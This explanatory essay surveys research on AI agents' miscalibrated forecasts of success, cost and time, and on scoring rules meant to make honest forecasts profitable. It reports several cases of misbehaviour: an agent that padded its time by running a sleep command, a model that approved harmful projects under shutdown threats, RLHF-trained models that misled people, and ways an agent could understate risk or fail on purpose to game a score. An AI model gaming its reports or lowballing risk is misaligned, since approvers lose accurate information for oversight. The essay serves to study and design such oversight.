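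Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. On 14 tasks, the models forecast their scores on the sample cases to within 5 points. They expected to score 7 points lower on the hidden cases but scored 20 points lower.

### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers of finished work to look for bugs and then estimate the chance of success, instead of asking them whether the solution was correct. The average forecast fell from 73 to 61 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 77 to 62 percent for Gemini and from 61 to 47 percent for Claude. The share of failed solutions with a forecast of 70 percent or more dropped from 72 to 45 percent.

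One solution, which failed, was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. An ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it a 25 percent chance.

A reviewer can make its forecasts more accurate by identifying the bad solutions or by lowering its forecasts for all of them. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts almost equally for solutions that worked (11 points) and solutions that failed (12 points). An approver could get the same benefit by subtracting a constant, and a standard statistical correction of the ordinary reviews gave much better calibration. Gemini lowered its forecasts by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude by 16 and 8. The larger drops for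 failures suggest that these two models identified real faults, but with 100 problems the difference could be due to chance.

The bug-finding instruction also reduced false agreement among the models. In 87 percent of cases, all three made the same prediction before the work about whether the agent would succeed, but they were right in only 13 percent of those cases. Using three models therefore offers little more protection than using one if they share the same optimism. With the instruction, all three agreed in 44 percent of cases and were right in 38 percent of those.

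Bug-finding reviews cost 52 cents per solution, compared with 23 cents for ordinary reviews, which is cheap if a bad solution would do damage. But the forecasts were still 20 to 40 points too high, and a reviewer can find only the faults that show up in the evidence it has. Cole and colleagues gave some agents an extra hour and told them to test every change on the sample cases and keep the old version unless the new one did better. These agents kept the old version far more often than agents given a neutral instruction, but they scored no better on the hidden cases.

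### Tokens and money

AI companies usually charge for agents by the *token*, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each could inspect the code and run commands before making its forecast.

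All eight AI agents underestimated their own resource use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would mean the two rise together perfectly. The forecasts could help identify expensive tasks, but not set a precise budget.

Some of the error is unavoidable. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the attempt that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest. Human experts' difficulty ratings also predicted token use only weakly. But randomness alone would make forecasts too high about as often as too low.

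The way agents work may explain some of the bias. At each step, the model reads the entire history of the task again. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to that history. After 20 steps the model has read:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens

After 30 steps, the agent has read 930,000 tokens. An agent that expects 20 steps and needs 30 underestimates the steps by a third but the tokens it reads by more than half. Consistent with this, the underestimate was largest for the tokens that models read, which made up most of the cost.

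Forecasting also costs money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task. GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, and its forecasts were about as accurate as most other models' forecasts.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on puzzles, search questions, software problems and running a simulated warehouse. The warehouse simulation used data from a real business, and the agent had to forecast money, time and storage space. At each step the agent gave a range for what it still needed, or declared the task impossible.

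In all 20 combinations of model and setting, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. No model's forecast ranges contained the true figure much more than half the time in any setting. For warehouse spending, projecting from the agent's spending so far was often as accurate as the agent's own forecast. In runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60 percent of the budget still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time.

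The warehouse results matter to approvers because the agent was forecasting what its purchases would cost someone else, and computing is often the smaller part of a plan's cost. The results also suggest that the agent in the previous section, which asks for more money halfway through, may sincerely believe it is nearly finished.

### Time

Forecasts of duration usually err the other way. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three recent agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then measured how long the agents took in separate runs without a time limit:

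| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

Individual forecasts were less accurate than the medians suggest. Fable's were typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.6, and Sol's by a factor of 3.8.

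Older models were worse at forecasting how long their work would take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 short tasks, most of which took seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their forecasts had no clear relation to how long a task took. Only six further tasks involved an agent working in several steps, and forecasts for those were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

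A language model has no internal clock, and its speed depends on hardware it has no information about. Its training data, however, includes a great deal about how long tasks take people. Garikaparthi suggests that models base their forecasts on these human durations, which would explain forecasts of minutes for work that takes seconds. Newer models seem to adjust for some of the difference between human speed and their own. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself.

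An agent can make its own forecast of how long a task will take come true by waiting. When users asked GPT-6 Astra to work for a set period, it finished within 5 percent of that period in 63 percent of runs. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish early and then ran a command to sleep. The forecasting experiment avoided this problem by using separate runs. But if a company rewards agents for finishing on schedule, an accurate forecast may show only that the agent can fill the time.

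### Errors in both directions

| Forecast | Newest models tested | Usual error | Does the error favour approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Too high | Yes |
| Score on hidden cases (Cole and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra | Too high | Yes |
| Tokens (Bai and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too low | Yes |
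| Remaining budget (Lin and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Too low | Yes |
| Time (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko) | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | Too high | No |

An agent trying to win approval would understate its time as well as its cost. Across two separate studies, GPT-5 underestimated how many tokens it would use but overestimated how many seconds it would take. The tasks differed, but poor self-knowledge explains this pattern much better than strategy does. The agents also weren't seeking approval in these experiments, so the results can't show how agents would behave if they were.

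Innocent errors can still get bad plans approved. Suppose a working piece of software is worth 10 dollars to a user and a failed one is worth nothing. The agent forecasts a 70 percent chance of success and a cost of 4 dollars:

0.70 × 10 − 4 = +3 dollars

If its true chance is 35 percent, as for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the cost turns out to be 5 dollars, the expected result is:

0.35 × 10 − 5 = −1.50 dollars

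The agent may also have estimated 15 minutes for a job that takes 6, but few users would reject a plan because of the extra nine minutes. Errors that make the plan look better than it is matter most to the decision.

The optimism in these tests was not strategic, but training may still have caused it. People may prefer confident answers, and a model trained on their ratings could have learned to be confident out of habit. The measurements would look the same whether the optimism came from this habit or from ignorance.

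### Harm and side effects

Agents' forecasts of the side effects of their own plans, such as deleted data or an outage, matter most for safety but are the least studied. No published experiment appears to have asked agents for the probabilities of such side effects and compared the answers with how often they occurred.

The closest evidence is about whether a model notices harm in someone else's plan. In *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), Northen and Wang had the open model Qwen3.6-27B play a risk analyst at a firm that lends to and insures development projects. Of the 47 proposals it reviewed, 27 would have caused serious, lasting ecological damage for a modest gain. The proposals never named the damage, and one described peat only as black, spongy ground that shook underfoot. The model still declined 99 percent of the harmful proposals.

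So a mid-sized model can recognise harm from indirect clues, at least when it has no incentive to ignore them. Foreseeing accidents in its own work is a different task, since the clues may be in a configuration file that it has misread. Recognising harm also doesn't show that the model can give a sensible numerical estimate of the risk.

The analyst had to give a risk score and the probability that the firm would suffer a material loss within 20 years. Northen and Wang published two answers in full for a loan to a fishing company that wanted to drag heavy gear across a bank of deep-sea coral. The original model, threatened with shutdown, recognised the coral but called it irrelevant, and put the probability of a loss at 5 percent. A version with extra training on ecological texts put it at 78 percent.

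The projects are fictitious, so nobody can check either number, and the 5 percent may even be the better estimate rather than an understatement. The researchers classed damage to a deep-water coral bank as harm that would not cost the lender much, and the form had no place for the probability of that damage. An approver who cares about side effects on other people or on nature has to ask for them separately, because an accurate forecast of the approver's own losses can leave them out.

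### Rewarding models for approval

Experiments on the incentive began with answers rather than plans. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback, the standard method of rewarding answers that people rate highly. They then gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models' answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

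El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. In the election setting, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, so real customers might have punished the deception more, or noticed it less.

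Both studies suggest that training a model for approval can make it more misleading without anyone intending it. But neither measured forecasts. One examined sales pitches, which have no outcome to compare them with, and the other examined answers to reading questions, which can be wrong but don't estimate costs.

Northen and Wang's experiment is closer in subject, although the model was the approver and the incentive came from its instructions, not from training. The model declined only 16 percent of the harmful proposals when it was told that approved financing volume was its only measure of performance and that the firm would decommission it if it missed its target. With a more extreme threat, the rate rose back to 35 percent, perhaps because the model recognised the threat as manipulation.

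In 101 of the 121 cases where the model approved a harmful proposal under pressure, its memo openly cited the target or the threat. The incentive seems to have changed what the model did about the harm much more than what it noticed. A proposer that wrote this frankly would be easy to catch, but these models had no training that rewarded them for hiding their reasons. The results also cover only decisions, so they don't show whether pressure lowered average risk scores.

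The effect may depend heavily on the model. In a related test by the same researchers, Qwen3.6-27B made harmful choices in 35 percent of decisions, compared with under 4 percent for the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

In another test, models had to write a pitch for the same harmful projects. The user asked for no caveats and said their job depended on the presentation. Each model had to declare what share of the text it would give to other considerations, which served as a measure of its disagreement with the request. The original model declared 16 percent. The version with ecological training, which had declined most of these projects when acting as an analyst, even under pressure, declared 2 percent, but its pitches contained at least as many counterarguments as the original model's. A model that is strict about other people's plans may therefore still report too little doubt when it has to present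 one, and the share it reports can differ from what it writes.

The experiment by Lovén and colleagues, described earlier, is still the most direct test of the effect on stated confidence, but they selected among a model's outputs instead of training the model.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train agents to get plans approved and measure how their forecasts change. Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same tasks in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. They would reward the first copy for finishing tasks properly. They would reward the second for getting its plans approved by someone who sees its forecasts, but nobody would check those forecasts against the results. They would also reward the third for getting its plans approved, but its approver would never see the forecasts. Comparing the second and third copies would show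 whether the forecasts changed because they helped win approval or because training for approval changes a model in general.

All the copies would then forecast the cost, duration, chance of success and side effects of the same fixed set of plans. If each copy forecast its own plans instead, a copy trained for approval might correctly forecast lower risks because it had also learned to propose safer plans. When the plans are identical, any difference between the forecasts must come from the copies.

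A sandbox would also provide evidence that nobody has for railways. Researchers could carry out the rejected plans as well as the approved ones, which would separate lowballing from the tendency to approve plans whose estimates happen to be too low. They could run each plan about a thousand times, enough to distinguish an 8 percent outage risk from a 10 percent one.

Telling lowballing from optimism would be harder. Researchers could ask the agent for a second forecast and tell it that nothing depends on the answer. If only the forecast in its plan were low, that would suggest lowballing. If both were low, the agent might believe its numbers, or it might have learned to give low numbers whenever anyone asks.

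The experiment would have to measure all four quantities, because forecasts of some could improve. Agents now overestimate how long their work will take, so a reward for approval that pushed time forecasts down would at first make them more accurate. A researcher who measured only duration might conclude that training for approval improves forecasts, even if it made forecasts of cost and side effects worse.

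A simpler version of the experiment needs no training. Researchers could give a model the same plans twice, once with a neutral request for a forecast and once after telling it that its work will continue only if the plan is approved. Lower forecasts in the second case would show that the model responds to the incentive when told about it. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the incentive has no effect, because the model could have learned in training to give low forecasts under both instructions.

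## Scoring a forecast when only approved plans have outcomes

AI agents forecast their own work poorly even when nothing depends on the answer, and a reward for approval would give them a reason to do worse. An obvious remedy is to reward accuracy as well, and the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of doing this for weather forecasts in 1950. The weather can be observed whatever the forecast was, but an agent's forecast decides whether its plan goes ahead, and a rejected plan never produces an outcome to compare with the forecast.

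Several schemes can still make honesty the most profitable policy. Each has a price, and rare harms strain all of them.

### The quadratic score

Brier's quadratic score is the squared-error penalty described earlier. If an agent reports a probability *r* that its database migration will cause an outage, and the true probability is q, it should expect a penalty of:

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

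The agent can't change q(1 − q). Even a perfect forecaster would expect that penalty, because it can't know whether this particular migration will fail. The other part, (r − q)², is zero only if the agent reports r = q, so the honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty, which makes the rule proper.

This argument depends on there being an outcome whatever the agent reports. Suppose the approver rejects any migration with a reported risk above 8 percent, and the developer gives the agent a reward of 1 minus the penalty for each plan that goes ahead and nothing for a rejected one. An agent that believes the risk is 10 percent gets nothing if it reports 10 percent, but expects 0.91 if it reports 8 percent. It will therefore understate the risk, even though its only interest in approval is the accuracy score.

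The developer could drop the payment of 1 and apply only the penalty. An agent whose migration has a true risk of 5 percent then expects to lose 0.0475 if the plan goes ahead and nothing if the approver rejects it, so it will report 9 percent to get a good plan rejected. Adding a constant to a score normally doesn't change a forecaster's incentives, but here it changes the agent's incentive from overstating the risk to understating it.

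### Talking the approver out of the better plan

The same problem appears when an approver chooses between plans. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave in 2010. Plan A has a 50 percent chance of success and plan B has a 25 percent chance. An expert who knows these chances gives a forecast for each plan, and the approver takes the plan with the higher forecast. The expert then receives the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. A perfect score is zero, and lower probabilities give more negative scores.

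If the expert is honest, the approver takes plan A, and the expert's expected score is:

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693

If the expert claims that plan A has only a 20 percent chance, the approver takes plan B. The expert gave an honest forecast for B, so its expected score is:

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

The lie about plan A doesn't lower the expert's score, because plan A is never carried out. The expert gains because a probable failure is easier to predict than an outcome with even odds. Othman and Sandholm proved that every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike has this problem if the approver always picks the plan that looks best.

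Paying a reviewer to improve someone else's forecast can backfire in a similar way. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. An earlier forecast gave solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. A second expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. The expert does better by correcting the solar forecast but also claiming that wind is hopeless. The company then invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for improving the solar forecast.

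### A penalty that makes honesty pay

For a single plan that the approver can only accept or reject, the right penalty is easy to work out. Take the migration with its cost fixed at 6,000 dollars, so that it passes if the reported risk is at most 8 percent. Approval is worth B to the agent, and the developer charges k times the quadratic penalty for any plan that goes ahead. Rejection earns nothing and costs nothing. An agent whose plan passes expects:

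B − k[q(1 − q) + (r − q)²]

Consider a plan with a true risk just over 8 percent. By reporting 8 percent, the agent can expect almost exactly B − k(0.08 × 0.92). This must not be positive, or the agent will lie to get the plan through. For a plan with a risk just under 8 percent, an honest agent expects nearly the same amount, and it must not be negative, or the agent will prefer rejection. Only one penalty satisfies both conditions:

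k = B / (0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 13.6B

A plan exactly at the threshold is then worth the same to the agent as a rejection. If the true risk is 10 percent, an agent that reports 8 percent expects to lose 0.23B, so it does better to report the true figure. If the true risk is 5 percent, an honest agent gains 0.35B.

Other penalties move the limit that the approver thought it had set:

| Penalty k | Highest true risk at which the agent wants approval | Value of that plan to the company |
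|---|---|---|
| 5B | 23% | −7,500 dollars |
| 10B | 11% | −1,600 dollars |
| 13.6B | 8% | 0 |
| 20B | 5.3% | +1,400 dollars |
| 30B | 3.5% | +2,300 dollars |

The model by Lovén and colleagues described earlier scored the agent's accuracy whether or not the approver let it act, and even a tiny reward for approval made exaggeration worthwhile. Here the agent can avoid the penalty by admitting that the risk is too high, because its plan is then rejected and has no outcome to score. This solution therefore depends on the same missing outcomes that cause the problem.

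Under this penalty, an agent that forecasts a risk of 8 percent loses 0.09B if the migration goes smoothly and 11.5B if there is an outage. The right k also differs from plan to plan. If a migration is so expensive that it is worth doing only at a risk of 2 percent or less, k has to be 51B. The calculation holds only if the agent can't adjust the cost forecast too, because a reported cost of 5,000 dollars would raise the permitted risk to 10 percent.

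Even the right penalty for each plan doesn't lead the agent to support the best one. Suppose the company can choose between a migration costing 6,000 dollars with a 5 percent risk and a more careful one costing 8,500 dollars with a 1 percent risk. The cheaper migration is worth 1,500 dollars to the company and the careful one 1,000, so the company should choose the cheaper one. With the penalty set correctly for each, the agent expects 0.35B from the cheaper migration and 0.66B from the careful one. It therefore gains by reporting a 9 percent risk for the cheaper migration so that the company chooses the careful one, which is the same problem Othman and Sandholm described.

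### Approving some bad plans at random

Chen and colleagues restore honest forecasts for every plan by giving each one some chance of going ahead. The approver divides each forecast's score by the probability that its plan would be carried out. If a plan with an unfavorable forecast still goes ahead one time in 20, its score counts 20 times as much when it does. The expected score is then the same as if every plan had gone ahead, so the expert gains nothing by influencing which plan is chosen.

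They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will neglect a question that the assistant never grades. If any question might be graded, and the rarely graded ones count for more, students have reason to prepare for all of them.

The approver can make random approvals as rare as it likes, but Chen and colleagues prove that it needs some to create a strict incentive for honesty about every plan. An expert has no reason to be accurate about a plan that is certain to be rejected. Random approvals mean that bad plans sometimes go ahead. If the company runs the losing migration one time in 20, it loses an average of 50 dollars each time an agent honestly reports the risk. That may be worth paying for good information, but nobody would run a plan with a serious chance of poisoning a river just to check a forecast.

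Random approval also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to get its plan approved. An agent that reports 8 percent instead of 10 raises its chance of approval from 5 percent to 100 and gains 0.95B. The lie adds only 0.02²k, or 0.0004k, to its expected penalty, so k would have to be about 2,400B to prevent it. For a plan only slightly over the limit, k would have to be far larger. The scheme suits an outside expert with no stake in the decision much better than it suits a proposer.

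### Cancelling the proposer's stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers experts who care about the decision. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's choice. If a booking is worth 100 dollars to the forecaster, the mayor deducts 100 dollars for choosing the hall. The forecaster's total payoff then depends only on accuracy. Boutilier proves that any scheme that makes honesty optimal must include this deduction.

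A company never learns whether a rejected migration would have failed, whereas the mayor sees the weather wherever the ceremony takes place. A deduction must therefore be combined with the threshold condition from the migration example. Approval should be worth 0.0736k to the agent, and a developer can achieve this by raising k or lowering the value of approval. If k equals B, a flat charge of 0.926B for each approval lowers its value to the required level. The agent's penalty for an outage after an 8 percent forecast is then 0.85B, instead of the 11.5B that would result from raising k alone.

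The drawback is that the approver has to know what approval is worth to the proposer. Boutilier shows that if the approver knows each stake only to within δ, the proposer can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The less sharply the score penalises errors, the further the forecast can stray. If the approver underestimates B by 2 percent, the agent can profitably push through plans with a risk of up to 10.4 percent under the small penalty. Under the large penalty, the limit barely moves, to 8.2 percent, so the approver needs to know the value of approval much more accurately when the penalty is small.

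A developer knows the reward it used in training but can't infer from it how strongly a trained agent favours approval. A contractor's stake is probably even harder to estimate, since it may include follow-on work. A contractor can also decline to take part, so the approver may have to pay it enough to make up for the deduction. Boutilier notes that this problem disappears if the approver can require a forecast, as an employer can. A company using an AI agent can also require one.

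Boutilier finds that keeping the threshold secret weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it, because a proposer can guess roughly where the threshold lies. An agent that submits thousands of plans could learn it quite precisely.

### Paying the proposer a share of the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that when the approver always follows the recommendation, every rule that makes honest advice optimal amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the outcome. A company that gives its adviser shares similarly wants the adviser to care about the company's results.

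One of their simplest rules pays the adviser:

m × y − m²/2

where m is the forecast net value and y is the actual one, both at least zero on average. It works like a sale of shares that each pay y. The first costs almost nothing and the price rises steadily, so an adviser who expects y to average 1.5 keeps buying until the price reaches 1.5. The number of shares it buys reveals its forecast.

In thousands of dollars, the cheaper migration from the earlier example is worth 1.5 and the careful one 1.0. An honest agent expects a score of 1.125 from the cheaper migration and 0.5 from the careful one, so it now favours the same plan as the company. It scores zero for a plan worth nothing, the same as for a rejected plan.

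Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the rule can reward the adviser for accurately forecasting a plan's average result, but not for accurately forecasting any particular harm. For example, a plan with a 5 percent chance of losing 50,000 dollars has the same average loss as one with a 25 percent chance of losing 10,000. Any extra reward for distinguishing between them would tempt the adviser to recommend plans whose results are easy to predict. An approver who wants to reject every plan with more than a 1 percent chance of deleting customer data therefore can't rely on this rule to get an accurate estimate of that probability.

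Shares also reflect only the results that someone measures and values. If damage to a river does not reduce y, the agent has no reason to avoid it. A reward for approval still distorts the advice. An agent that gets 10 percent of the net value plus a reward worth 50 dollars for approval will support any plan that loses the company less than 500 dollars.

The result implies that when several experts advise on a decision and any of them might change it, none of them can be allowed to gain if the plan fails. If a company rewarded a second agent, acting as a reviewer, for predicting disasters that then occur, that agent would gain from letting a disastrous plan through.

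### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and reward each one with its accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the approver toward a predictable plan no longer helps a forecaster, because it makes forecasting easier for both.

In the example with plans A and B, suppose one forecaster understates A's chance of success as 20 percent and the other honestly reports 50 percent. The approver believes the more favourable forecast for each plan and takes A. The liar's expected log score is −0.916 and the honest forecaster's is −0.693, so the liar loses 0.223 and its rival gains the same amount. If both had understated A, either could have gained by switching to the truth. Overstating a bad plan also fails, because as long as one forecaster's inflated figure gets the plan approved, the other can report the truth without changing the decision and get a better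 score.

Hudson proves that the approver then gets the best plan whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its report. The approver can also use the average of the two forecasts if its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, all plans alike and both forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules have this property. Developers are therefore unlikely to create such an incentive by accident.

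Hudson also tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the action that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson trained the forecasting models so that they could learn from how their forecasts affected the decision.

Models trained only on their own accuracy learned to manipulate. They became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising. Zero-sum training between two differing forecasts from one model also reduced manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than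 training in which forecasts did not influence decisions.

The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in training, but its setting is very different from that of an agent planning a migration. Hudson's proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of one language model may instead make the same mistake, like the three models in the previous section that agreed on wrong predictions. Their scores would then cancel out, and neither copy would be penalized for the mistake.

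The forecasters must also have no stake in approval. If both gain B when the plan goes ahead, either can report 8 percent instead of 10, and an approver who believes the more favourable figure will approve the plan. The lie costs 0.0004k, as before. Competition therefore works better for paying independent forecasters than for disciplining the agent that wrote the plan.

### A bonus formula for costs

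A cost forecast is a dollar amount rather than a probability, so it needs a different rule. The Soviet Union introduced one in 1971. Factory managers had been understating what they could produce to get easy targets, so planners made the bonus depend on the target the factory chose as well as its output. The American economist Weitzman analysed the formula in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) and pointed out that it would also work for the cost of a government contract.

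For a project with forecast cost F and actual cost C, the formula becomes:

- The contractor receives a base payment minus β for every dollar of F.
- If C is below F, the contractor gains α for every dollar of the difference.
- If C is above F, it loses γ for every dollar of the difference.

The planners required α to be smaller than β, and β to be smaller than γ. Take α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6. A contractor that raises its forecast by a dollar loses 20 cents for certain. If the cost turns out below the forecast, the contractor gets 10 cents back, and if the cost turns out above it, the contractor saves 60 cents. It should keep raising the forecast until these balance. Writing P for the probability that the actual cost stays within the forecast:

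β = αP + γ(1 − P), so P = (γ − β) / (γ − α) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Under this formula, the contractor's best forecast is therefore the 80th percentile, the cost that the contractor has an 80 percent chance of not exceeding. If the migration's cost follows a bell curve with an average of 6,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 1,000, the best forecast is about 6,840 dollars. The Soviet rules set α at least 30 percent below β and γ at least 30 percent above it. When both differences are exactly 30 percent, P is one half and the best forecast is the median.

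An approver can choose the percentile to suit its purpose. A company that would struggle to find extra money mid-project might want a figure that only one project in ten exceeds, while a company comparing many small projects might prefer the median. Because α is above zero, the contractor still gains by saving money after approval, so it is less tempted to spend a padded budget.

But a percentile can leave out a rare disaster. The migration avoids an outage nine times out of ten, so the 80th percentile of its cost is 6,000 dollars. An agent could honestly forecast that figure and earn the maximum expected bonus without disclosing the risk of an outage. An approver who uses this formula has to ask for the probability of an outage separately.

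The formula doesn't remove the reward for approval either, but the threshold condition from the migration example applies here too. Suppose the company will accept a cost of at most 5,000 dollars. The base payment and the value of approval should add up to 1,000 dollars, so that the contractor gains nothing from a job that costs exactly 5,000. A contractor that knows the job will cost 6,000 and forecasts 5,000 would lose 600 dollars.

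Weitzman also saw a weakness in how planners set targets. They tended to raise next year's target for a factory that did well, so managers had reason to hold back. AI agents would have a similar incentive. If a company cuts an agent's budgets whenever it spends less than forecast, an agent that learns from repeated tasks may start spending up to the limit. Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see it work before judging it. He cited reports that some factories had trouble applying it and that planners were unsure how strictly to enforce the bonuses when circumstances changed.

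### Harms too rare to score

All these rules work on average, and for a rare harm the average can take a very long time to appear. If each plan has a 1 percent risk of deleting customer data, the chance that 100 independent plans pass without incident is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each approved plan has a 1 percent risk of an incident, an agent that calls every plan perfectly safe has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 approvals without one. In that case, its quadratic score will be slightly better than that of an honest agent, which takes a small penalty for each forecast of 1 percent. An approver needs to see about 300 plans without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 percent.

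The quadratic score barely distinguishes the two agents even in the long run, because reporting zero instead of 1 percent adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty per plan. The log score penalizes false certainty much more harshly: an agent scores minus infinity if an event it called impossible occurs. But that penalty applies only once the first incident has happened, and that incident may be the event the approver most wanted to avoid.

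The penalty needed for honesty also grows as the permitted risk shrinks. If the limit is 1 percent, k has to be 101B, and the proposer loses 99 times what approval was worth if an incident follows a 1 percent forecast. At a limit of 0.01 percent, the loss is nearly 10,000 times what approval was worth. Whether a contractor can be fined that much depends on what the law allows and what the firm can pay.

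Forecasts are easier to score for AI agents than for contractors because thousands of users may run the same model. Among 100,000 plans that each carry a 1 percent risk, about 1,000 will go wrong, which gives a developer who receives the results ample evidence. The evidence is much weaker for harms that happen once in a million plans or that nobody recognises as the result of a plan.

### Training agents on outcomes

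Developers can use scoring rules as training rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model gives an answer and its confidence c, and its reward is:

x − (c − x)²

where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since x² equals x, this simplifies to 2cx − c², which is exactly twice the share-selling rule from Oesterheld and Conitzer. An honest model that is right with probability p expects p². It therefore gains both from being right more often and from stating its confidence correctly.

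The log score would also be dangerous here, because it could give a model a reason to fail on purpose. A model with a 50 percent chance of being right would expect 0.5 for correctness and a penalty of 0.69 for uncertainty, for a total of −0.19. It could score zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. With the quadratic penalty, an honest attempt has an expected score of 0.25, which is better than failing on purpose.

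In October 2026, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extended this kind of reward from single answers to whole tasks. Its author, Ashutosh Hathidara of SAP, had a small open model play a text-based game of household chores and state at every step how likely it was to finish the task. The training reward compared each stated probability with the task's outcome. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

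Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, and always forecasting the success rate would have closed the gap almost entirely. The tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident provide better evidence of improvement. Before training, 49 percent of those steps belonged to successful attempts, and afterwards 56 to 66 percent did, compared with 20 percent of attempts overall. Since the gain came from recognising hard tasks, an approver could use such forecasts to decide which tasks to delegate, but they would help little in choosing between two plans for the same task.

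He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to decide when to abstain, which resembles an agent deciding whether to submit a plan. The user states a required accuracy p, and the model answers or abstains. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p/(1 − p). At a required accuracy of 92 percent, a wrong answer loses 11.5 times what a correct one earns. The ratio is the same in the migration because under both rules, acting at the threshold has the same expected value as doing nothing.

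An earlier attempt to train a model with this penalty had failed, and He et al. at ByteDance found that the cause was how a common training method scales rewards. The method compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If three attempts are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets the same training signal whether the penalty is 1 or 11.5. The size of the penalty affects the signal only in groups that also include an abstention, and these were rare. With this method, a developer could raise the penalty for understated risks many times over and see almost no effect.

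Removing the division restored the signal but made training unstable, because the largest penalties outweighed the rest. The researchers therefore scaled down all the rewards for demanding targets as training went on, which leaves the best decision unchanged. As the required accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent target. They did not train or test beyond 90 percent, but the migration requires 92 percent and most safety limits would be far stricter.

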